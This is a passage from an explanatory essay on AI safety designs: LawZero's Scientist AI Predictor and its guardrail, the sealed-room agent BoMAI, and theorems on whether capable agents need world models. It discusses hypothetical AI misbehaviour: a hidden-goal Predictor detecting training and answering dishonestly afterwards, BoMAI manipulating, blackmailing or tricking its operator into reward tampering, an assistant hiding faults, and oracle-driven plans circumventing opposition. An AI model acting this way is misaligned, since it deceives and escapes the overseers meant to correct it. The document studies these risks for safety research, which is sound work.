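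The Predictor learns from this fixed dataset, D_n, by moving towards a Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world and, like AIXI's weights, favours models with short descriptions. P_n(y | x) is the probability that a perfect reasoner with this prior would give to statement y in context x after seeing the data. The Predictor's estimate is Q(y | x). It might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. Its developers would start from a randomly initialised network, because existing language models have learned from uncontextualized text.

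Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a narrow sense. Its answers can be wrong, but they depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model used, and never on the effects the answers might have.

For harder questions, a second learned model called the Explainer proposes statements that would help to settle the answer. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and averages over the possibilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Explainer responds to the question about the bank by proposing that the bank is hiding large losses. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2. It gives a run a probability of 0.3 if there are hidden losses and 0.05 if there aren't, so its answer is

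0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

The Explainer can propose misleading statements without doing much harm, because the Predictor checks them. When the data record that someone claimed x, the Explainer must also propose "x is true" as a possible explanation. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of claims. Without that training, it might treat "x is true" as a question about what people would say, and go back to imitating them.

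Nobody has published a working method for contextualization. The July paper states what the method must achieve but leaves the method itself for later.

Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. The designers choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system declines to answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more:

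logit Q(H | do(release q)) − logit Q(H | do(withhold)) ≥ α

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

Bengio and colleagues think a perfect definition of H would be as hard to find as Shimi and Hubinger's missing definition of deception. But they argue that their definition can be imperfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, so training doesn't teach the Predictor to get around it.

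### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training restricts the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of the network). None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have already happened or are only predicted or wanted.

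| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error after deployment | Choosing the checkpoint that best fits the fixed dataset |
| Rewarding answers that prevent bank runs | Training the Predictor to say which answers would prevent bank runs |
| Rewarding answers that users approve of | Recording what users said about an answer, for a later training run |
| Feeding the effects of released answers back into the current run | Adding those effects to a larger dataset for a later run |

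The rule forbids rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, even good ones. If developers rewarded it for preventing harm, it might learn to choose answers for their effects, and nobody could be sure it would pursue only the effects the developers wanted.

In the bank example, suppose one checkpoint forecasts a 0.10 probability of a run and another forecasts 1. The second has the lower expected error once its forecast is published, so choosing checkpoints by their results after publication would favour the one that causes the run. The first does better on past banks for which nobody published a forecast. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of problem when population-based training selected agents for effects that their own learning rule ignored.

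The rule may be hard to follow for long. Bengio and colleagues also say that results from deployment must not influence which future Predictors are selected. A company that withdraws a Predictor after a scandal and keeps one that customers like is selecting on those results.

The paper also gives a mathematical definition, based on symmetry. Consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling σ,

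Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In other words, it treats futures alike if the prior cannot distinguish them. A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one Predictor to another is exactly as likely as the same step between their relabelled versions:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))

where ν gives the probability of each training step. The posterior P_n passes the first test, and so does a useless Predictor that always answers 0.5. A randomly initialised network would almost certainly fail it, because its errors are lopsided. The design therefore requires only the training process to be invariant.

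In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in this range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without losing accuracy. To bring it to +5, the Predictor would forecast 3/4 at both +3 and −3. But the mirror image of this world is equally likely under the prior, so an invariant Predictor that forecasts 3/4 at +3 must forecast 1/4 at −3. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5.

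It can still steer the marker to 0 by forecasting 1/4 at +3 and 3/4 at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection is stronger when the world has more symmetries that the Predictor's language can express, and that the formal requirement is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour. They leave for future work exactly how the formal requirement relates to the informal rule.

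### Forecasts that take their own publication into account

The Predictor must treat its released answers as interventions, as in causal decision theory. For the bank, it has to answer questions such as

Q(run | do(printed forecast = 0.5))

The correct answer is 0.5. Without the do-notation, the Predictor might treat a high printed forecast as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If training includes such a calculation, the training signal must not flow back through the printed number into the network. This restriction ensures that training never pushes the Predictor to print a number with convenient effects.

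Each of these questions has only one correct answer. The difficulty comes in deciding what to release, because the released number q should be a fixed point:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Several numbers may satisfy this equation, or none. The scaffold chooses a number using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no number satisfies the equation, it can choose one that comes close.

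The only self-consistent forecast of a run on the bank is 0.5. If the designers count a run as harm, releasing that forecast would raise the log-odds of harm from about −2.2 to 0, so a scaffold that blocks increases of more than 1 would withhold it. The newspaper would then avoid causing a run but have no forecast to print. The analysis assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but depositors who knew why the system had refused might not be reassured.

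At another bank, 0.1 and 0.6 might both be self-consistent forecasts of the probability of a run. A scaffold that minimised harm would choose 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that the choice could be made without considering consequences, perhaps by picking the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, the system would output 0.6, making a run six times as likely as if it had output 0.1. The July design can avoid that result, but only because its scaffold is designed to favour some outcomes over others.

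Critics of the 2025 version objected that a system predicting as if it did not exist would be less accurate because, like a counterfactual oracle, it would leave out its readers' reactions. The 2026 design no longer predicts this way. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions about what would happen if the system gave a particular answer and readers responded to it.

The new design has a different accuracy problem. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring correct answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. As with Heitzig's ranges, events can test only the prediction for the forecast that the newspaper actually prints. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy examples of self-affecting predictions to the dataset, and require the Predictor to reuse causal mechanisms learned from past events. Nobody has shown that these measures would be enough to predict a real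 panic.

### The safety bound

Training aims for the posterior P_n but only approximates it. The main theorem concerns the chance that the approximation is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with refusing every question. For example, if H would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 with every question refused and A_safe is 0.1, a Predictor is dangerous if it raises that probability above about 1.1 in 1,000.

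The theorem sorts Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training loss. It then states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes networks before any training. In each loss band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. Suppose, with invented values, that no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion and that training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000. The bound is then

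1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell and grows by at most a factor of C_bad during training, so its average over all the bands is at most C_bad × R_shell. The result assumes, without proving, that dangerous Predictors are rare in every band and that training does not make them much more common. According to the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. No published experiment has measured either.

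The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming the users would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 people. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

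0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the calculation treats the mistakes as independent. A Predictor might underestimate harm that builds up slowly, and this one fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a hundred had the fault, the dangerous fraction would be 1 in 100.

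An appendix gives a more detailed bound for a single loss band:

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. K_μ measures any bias towards danger in the starting networks, and N is the number of different patterns of mistakes that would cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare such patterns are among all the ways a Predictor can be wrong. With made-up values of 7, 0, 5 and 33 for these terms, the bound is e^(−21), or about one in 1.3 billion. If harmful mistakes tended to occur together and dΨ fell to 12, the bound would be e^0 = 1. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dΨ could collapse if harmful mistakes lie in directions where a network can vary a lot without changing its loss. They expect related evidence, such as paraphrases and contradictions, to expose a systematic error, but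 whether it would depends on the data.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal favouring dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This makes training less likely to select for harm, but it doesn't show that C_bad is small. Almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one, and a trained network may differ in many ways from the rare random networks that do. Some of those differences could make trained networks dangerous more often, even if the training signal never depends on consequences.

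Those rare networks are also very hard to sample. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss, perhaps with sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, which may be wrong. If the dataset contains no evidence that a substance is toxic, a Predictor that predicts it is harmless can count as safe. The theorem further assumes that the perfect posterior stays within A_safe over a whole deployment. With a guardrail threshold of 0.01, a thousand answers could each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.005 without triggering the guardrail. If these effects added up, they would raise the log-odds by 5, multiplying the odds of harm by about 148. The dataset and prior must also be neutral, meaning that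 nobody has designed them to make honest predictions lead to harm.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a weaker result. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. This result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that developers would have in practice.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but also that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The claim about trade-offs is stronger than the theorem, which gives the same bound for accurate and inaccurate Predictors. Withholding risky answers also makes the system less useful, as in the bank example.

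### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous Predictor to cause serious harm. R_shell and C_bad therefore already include this case.

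That reply is correct about the theorem, but it does not show that inner optimisers are rare. An inner optimiser could be a single compact fault that produces thousands of coordinated mistakes, and multiplying small probabilities is least reliable when mistakes share a cause. Consequence-invariant training does remove one reason to expect such a fault, because it would never reward the optimiser for achieving its goal. The optimiser could survive only if it helped with prediction or raised the training loss too little for training to remove it.

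The damage could be too small, because the loss is an average over many questions. If safety questions make up 1% of training and the Predictor misjudges one in a thousand of them, the mistakes affect only one question in 100,000. The design requires training to give safety questions some minimum weight, but the paper doesn't say how much would be enough.

A Predictor might also behave differently during training than afterwards. In an experiment listed in LawZero's *Research*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave several sentences to language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. While the models processed one of the sentences, the researchers masked parts of their internal activity or added noise to it. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar masking, called dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss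 whether a model could use it to recognize that it is being trained. A Predictor with a hidden goal might then answer safety questions honestly in training and dishonestly afterwards, with no effect on its training loss. However, the experiment tested ordinary language models and showed only that they can detect such changes, and developers could train a Predictor without dropout.

Another objection is that a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to help, because its statements affect the final probability. Training would penalise a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, because it would be inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities. If the Predictor assigned substantial probability to a hidden schemer being behind some of the data,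 that hypothesis should appear among the explanations.

This works only for knowledge that the model can express in words. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might hold beliefs that no statement expresses, and describe this problem as partly mitigated. They argue that the safety bound does not require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it causes coordinated mistakes. A network can carry clear information that its answers leave out, as with the Qwen model that denied noticing injected concepts.

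### Limited data, computing power and cost

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic world, and no dataset is infinite. Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy results hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Short of that limit, they recommend safety margins and withholding answers when the Predictor is unsure. If a guardrail should block any action with more than a 1% risk of harm, and its estimates can be off by 0.3 percentage points, it should start blocking at an estimated risk of 0.7%.

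Setting such a margin requires knowing how large the errors are. LawZero is studying ways to measure uncertainty in synthetic environments, according to *LawZero*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

One version of the paper's test for overconfidence counts a failure when the Predictor assigns more than 95% probability to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people normally ask, such failures become rare among those questions. They might remain common among questions that a hostile user would look for, and the safety argument does not cover such attacks. It also does not cover isolated accidental errors, although a single error by a guardrail could let through a serious harm.

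Another worry is that agents that run experiments and learn from the results would outcompete a system limited to prediction. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases, run programs and use other tools on the Predictor's behalf. These tools may reduce the Predictor's error on the current question, but they must not train it to influence the world. The safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor on the results of its own interactions, so the system has to do without one of the main ways in which agents improve.

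Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle predict text as well as a language model given the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Contextualizing a huge body of text and training from scratch would both be expensive. Each answer may also require several explanations and two estimates of harm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

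*AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as an important part of a safer system but recommends adding other, partly independent controls. These would help because the guardrail uses the same Predictor to answer a question and to judge whether the answer is safe to release. If the Predictor lacked information about a chemical's dangers, for example, it could give a harmful answer and approve it.

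The central claims remain untested. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research papers included no experiment on the Predictor. LawZero was still seeking researchers for the winter 2027 MATS programme to test whether contextualization reduces biased preferences learned from unreliable text. Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

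Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which researchers further train an existing language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, then compare its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models. But any goals the model had already learned by imitating people might survive the new training, so a bad result would not show that a Predictor trained from scratch would have the same problem.

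## Whether capable agents need a model of their own effects

The Predictor in the Scientist AI design may forecast the effects of its own answers. Other designs depend on leaving that knowledge out. Byrnes wanted an oracle that did not know it existed, and an LCDT agent plans as though no other agent will react to its actions. If a system must understand its own influence to be capable, these designs will either stay weak or lose their restrictions as they improve.

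A designer can try to avoid this conflict by ensuring that the system really has no useful influence on the outside world. The system can then learn without restriction, because an accurate model will predict that trying to influence the world would achieve nothing useful.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a variant of AIXI built on this idea. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges.

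The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.6 points at each. At the third step, BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave and hire hackers to seize control of its rewards. BoMAI would then lose the 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points from the remaining steps and gain nothing, because the hackers could only affect later episodes.

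In a causal influence diagram of this arrangement, BoMAI's actions affect the outside world, but no path leads from there back to the rewards of the same episode. BoMAI therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world. Shimi and Hubinger objected to time limits because nobody knows where to set them, but here the limit is the moment the door opens.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also design the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and the next, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the apparatus. They consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that a person stops too few, about one every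 few years.

BoMAI would be very capable in theory. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the true description of the world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, and nobody could build it.

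### Why a favourable diagram is not enough

The diagram shows how the room works, but BoMAI acts on a model it has learned. Cohen and colleagues point out that two models could fit everything BoMAI has seen. In one, its reward is the number that the operator types, and in the other it is whatever number ends up in a certain cell of the computer's memory.

The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But the second gives BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will later alter the cell. Cohen and colleagues warn that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram do not guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave nicely. The bank forecaster had the same problem, because four different rules fitted its historical data equally well.

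The proposed remedy is a prior that favours the first model. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. The program must output each reward during the episode, so if a reward depends on what the operator does after leaving, the program must compute those later events in advance, using the limited memory. If outside events do not affect the current episode, the program can compute them after the episode ends, using the unlimited memory.

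The prior therefore penalises the limited memory, giving each program a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

If β is 0.1 and the tampering model needs 20 more cells than the honest one, this factor makes the tampering model's starting weight 10^20 times smaller. Evidence would not offset this, because both models have made the same predictions so far. BoMAI then plans as if the outside world were frozen during each episode. This is false, but it does not lead to mistakes about reward, because nothing that happens outside can reach the room before the episode ends.

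To prove that this works, Cohen and colleagues need what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. A model is benign if the episode's rewards in it do not depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during that episode. The assumption is that any model that predicts BoMAI's experience accurately enough but is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence seldom keeps favouring false models over the true model by a wide margin. The probability that it favours the high-memory models over the true model by a factor of 1,000 infinitely often is at most 1 in 1,000. If β is small enough for the prior to favour the true model by more than this factor, BoMAI will eventually stop using the high-memory models, with a probability above 99.9%. The models it still uses need no more memory than the true model, so by the assumption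 the accurate ones are all benign. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The assumption is less secure than the proof. A perfectly accurate model has to describe how the operator would respond to anything BoMAI might print, while a rival model only has to be accurate about what BoMAI actually prints. The rival could save memory by being wrong about messages BoMAI never prints, and use that memory for a false rule that makes some plan involving the outside world look rewarding. Cohen and colleagues do not prove that such a rival would need more memory.

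Cohen and colleagues do offer some evidence that larger environments take more memory. In the 2021 version, they compare neural-network agents from a public leaderboard on ten simple control tasks, using the width of each network's largest layer as a stand-in for memory. The widths range from 8 units for a task with 3 state variables to 1,600 for a task with 24. But an easier version of the 24-variable task, with the same number of variables, took only 400 units. These networks were also built to choose actions and may not have modelled their environments at all. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say it does not settle the matter.

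The theorem also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles on a benign model. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, since the mentor can demonstrate this. They think it would learn this long before it could form detailed plans about a world it never sees. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition.

### Influence that the room allows

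The sealed room does not stop BoMAI from influencing the operator. In the fault-report example, BoMAI would hide the fault if this earned more reward before the episode ended. When asked to solve a problem, it has an incentive to give whatever answer the operator will find convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think the failure is safe enough to correct by trial and error. An operator who finds a flaw in one proposal can use a later episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next proposal.

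They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would not care whether the damage happened. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence is weaker if BoMAI has already given the operator a useful-looking design with a hidden purpose, because the operator may carry out the threat unknowingly.

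In one variant of BoMAI, the operator gives no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of some future event and enters a probability for it. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to what happened. The agent therefore gains by making the operator better informed. For example, if it thinks an event is 80% likely, moving the operator's estimate from 50% to 80% raises its expected score from about −0.69 to −0.50.

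This agent could also improve its score by making predicted events come true. To remove that incentive, the designers make it forecast the record of outcomes from past entries alone and assume, falsely, that its own actions cannot change the record. Cohen and colleagues still want the sealed room, because without it the agent could gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

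### What an agent must know to cope with change

BoMAI's designers can make the safe model true, but most useful systems will work among people who react to them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems on what a capable agent must know about its environment.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and must keep deciding well when its environment changes. The changes are interventions that fix or alter a variable in the environment, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret is

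δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including the arrows and the probabilities. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the worst-case error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where a variable affects how much utility varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

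The proof recovers the model by finding the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a made-up example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and scores 1 if this suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. An experimenter who can control the weather leaves it alone with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. If the natural chance of rain is p, the chance is now

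qp + (1 − q)

The best decision changes when this equals 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.2. An agent with regret of up to 0.02 might switch slightly too early or too late, but the experimenter would still get an estimate of p between about 0.18 and 0.22.

The experimenter can find causes by repeating the test after changing something else. If seeding the clouds moves the switching point and adjusting a barometer does not, then the clouds affect the rain and the barometer doesn't. The experimenter can infer this from the agent's choices about the umbrella, without the agent reporting any beliefs.

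The theorem shows little about an agent's own influence, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect any of the environmental variables that determine utility. The umbrella example satisfies this assumption because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. Ordinary classification also satisfies it, as does generating text if the output doesn't enter the training data. Most control tasks violate it, because the agent's actions change the state that determines its reward. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to these tasks, since they used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, but they did not prove that it does.

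For the bank in the earlier examples, the theorem covers a forecast that nobody reads but not a printed one, which changes what depositors do and so whether the forecast is right. The theorem therefore does not prove that a robust forecaster must model its own effects.

But such a forecaster might have to learn nearly everything it would need to model its own influence. Suppose it must cope with a rival newspaper printing a forecast of 0.5. To predict correctly whether the bank will fail, it must know how depositors react to printed forecasts. It then only has to realise that the same depositors read its own. Hubinger thought a learner would tend to use the same machinery for itself and for a system just like it, because doing so is simpler. Byrnes hoped to design the system so that it wouldn't make this connection.

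### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

The second theorem deals directly with the effects of an agent's actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. In the paper, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

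A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that length,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

The theorem says that such an agent's choices determine an estimate of each probability P, with an error no larger than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that has its intended result 20% of the time, the largest possible errors are:

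| Longest goal the agent can handle | Failure rate up to 0.1 | Failure rate up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 sub-goals | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that can handle very long goals must have a fairly accurate model even if its failure rate is high, except when it comes to rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs once in a thousand attempts, an agent in the middle row with a failure rate of 0.1 could misjudge its probability by 0.0047, almost five times the true value, and might not have learned about that outcome at all.

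In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a colleague signs a form 20% of the time when asked, and the agent must ask 50 times. It can aim for at most r signatures or for more than r. When r is 9, the agent is more likely to get more than 9 signatures, with a probability of about 0.56. When r is 10, it is more likely to get at most 10, with a probability of about 0.58. A perfect agent therefore switches goals at r = 10. Researchers who see only which goal the agent pursues can divide 10 by 50 to recover the 20% rate. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how far off that point can be.

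The theorem does not distinguish people from objects. If the environment's states include the overseer's reactions, an agent that is good at achieving many-step goals involving the overseer must encode how the overseer reacts. But real people don't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. The agent cannot observe everything about them, and a colleague who has refused to sign 40 times will probably respond differently to the next request.

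Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

The bound also gives an idea of how much performance an agent loses by planning with a deliberately false model. Suppose a person responds to a request 90% of the time, but the agent's behaviour implies a figure of 65%. An error of 0.25 is possible only if (n − 1)(1 − δ) is at most 2.88. With goals of up to 30 sub-goals, there must then be at least one goal on which the agent is at most a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. Shimi and Hubinger accepted this type of loss for LCDT. It may be tolerable if it affects only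 goals that developers don't want the agent to pursue, but the theorem does not show that the loss would be limited to those goals.

### Short-sighted agents

When n is 1, the bound involves dividing by zero, so it places no limit on the error. To find out whether short-sighted agents need no world model or their proof had failed to detect one, Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

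Suppose the agent can get a signature by asking in person, which works 90% of the time, or by leaving a note, which works 40% of the time. It asks in person, and it would do the same if the figures were 51% and 50%, because it only has to know which method works better. An observer therefore can't infer either figure from its choice.

This is encouraging for proposals based on myopia, but a myopic agent may still be harmful or know about its effects. The fault-report assistant can choose to lie if it knows only that hiding the fault works more often than reporting it, even if it doesn't know that the rates are 90% and 40%. The theorem shows only that optimal myopic behaviour doesn't require a detailed world model. A trained system may still have one for another reason, such as having learned to predict text.

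The theorem also uses a narrower idea of myopia than some of the proposals. A MONA agent looks only one step ahead, but the overseer's approval can reflect what will happen much later. An agent that learns to choose good first steps for many long tasks might learn a lot about what those steps lead to. Whether it must learn this depends on the tasks and on how detailed the approval is, and neither theorem addresses this question.

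### Having a model and acting on it

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent might have learned a huge table of good responses. An outsider could still work out the probabilities of its actions' effects from the table, but the agent might never compare the effects of two actions. Evidence that a system contains a model of its effects is therefore not evidence that it chooses its actions for those effects.

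The theorems therefore do not count against the Scientist AI Predictor, which is meant to have such a model but not use it to steer events. They are more of a problem for someone who wants an agent to complete long and varied tasks among people without learning how people respond.

A variation on the 2025 theorem may help to tell these cases apart. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts consistently with its own model, instead of assuming that it performs well in the real world. Their method then recovers that model, even if it is false. Applied to one of Holtman's agents, the method should recover the altered planning model, so developers could check whether the alteration was still there. It would not reveal any accurate model that the agent had learned but did not use for planning.

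*World Models in Pieces* (2026) extends this work to agents that do better on some tasks than others, which it takes to be true of every general agent. For each transition from one state to another by a given action, the paper defines a set of goals that test that transition, and uses the agent's performance on those goals to bound the model's error. It also focuses on high performance over short horizons, whereas the 2025 bound can rely on very long goals.

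This transition-by-transition approach suits the safety proposals better because a developer may want an agent to understand a machine in detail but know little about its overseer. Strong performance on the relevant goals could show that the agent models the overseer's reactions accurately, but weak performance could not show that it lacks such a model. The agent might understand the overseer and plan badly, or deliberately do badly on the test.

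Behaviour is also a limited guide to what an agent will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that an agent acts on a world model, and derive bounds on how it could behave in environments where nobody has observed it, which limit any prediction based on behaviour alone. In the fault-report example, an LCDT assistant and an ordinary one both report their faults while honesty is the best way to be allowed to continue. If hiding a fault later becomes a much better way to be allowed to continue, only the ordinary assistant will start to lie, and the earlier honest reports would not have shown which assistant that was.

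### When people carry out the answers

In the 2025 theorem, an agent is a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. An oracle that gives good advice fits this definition too. If someone repeatedly asks it for the next step towards a goal and takes that step, the two together do what an agent would do alone. An oracle that can advise well on long enough goals must therefore encode an accurate model of what its recommended actions do.

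An oracle AI can produce a dangerous plan without modelling how its own answers affect the reader. If someone asks it for actions that will have a certain effect, it would choose the plan for that effect on the world.

Veedrac's forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that the distinction between agents and other systems is less reassuring than it seems. In its central story, somebody asks a language model with no goals of its own for a way to get a lot of paperclips, then runs the code the model writes. The code calls the model again to decide what to do next. On this view, the danger comes from searching for extremely effective plans, and an agent is only one way for such a plan to take effect.

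Arbital's entry on advanced nonagents supports a similar conclusion. An ordinary agent observes the world, builds a model, forecasts what its options would lead to, chooses one and carries it out. If people carry out an oracle's plans, they take over only the last step. The oracle still searches for the plan, and the people may not understand why the plan works.

The amount of searching matters because harmful plans can be rare and still score highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in 10,000 gets an outstanding score in a way that would horrify its users. A person who thinks of ten plans and asks the oracle to forecast each one has about a 0.1% chance of including such a plan. A system that uses the same honest oracle to search a million plans will find about a hundred of them and rank them at the top of its list.

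The main reply is that a system whose outputs are not selected for their effects does not adapt to overcome resistance. If a consequence-blind oracle gives a harmful answer and someone refuses to act on it, the oracle does not look for another way to get the same result. An agent that wanted the result would try again, and might hide its next attempt. People can therefore find and correct the oracle's bad answers as ordinary errors, without having to outwit it.

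This reply is strong for a single answer, but weaker when a person or program feeds the results back and asks again. Suppose a plan has five steps, and opponents have a 20% chance of blocking each attempt. A fixed plan succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If a program asks the oracle for an alternative whenever a step fails, and the alternative is equally likely to work, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the plan about 82% of the time. With two alternatives per step, the plan succeeds about 96% of the time. The combined system now works around its opponents, even though the oracle still has no preference about the outcome.

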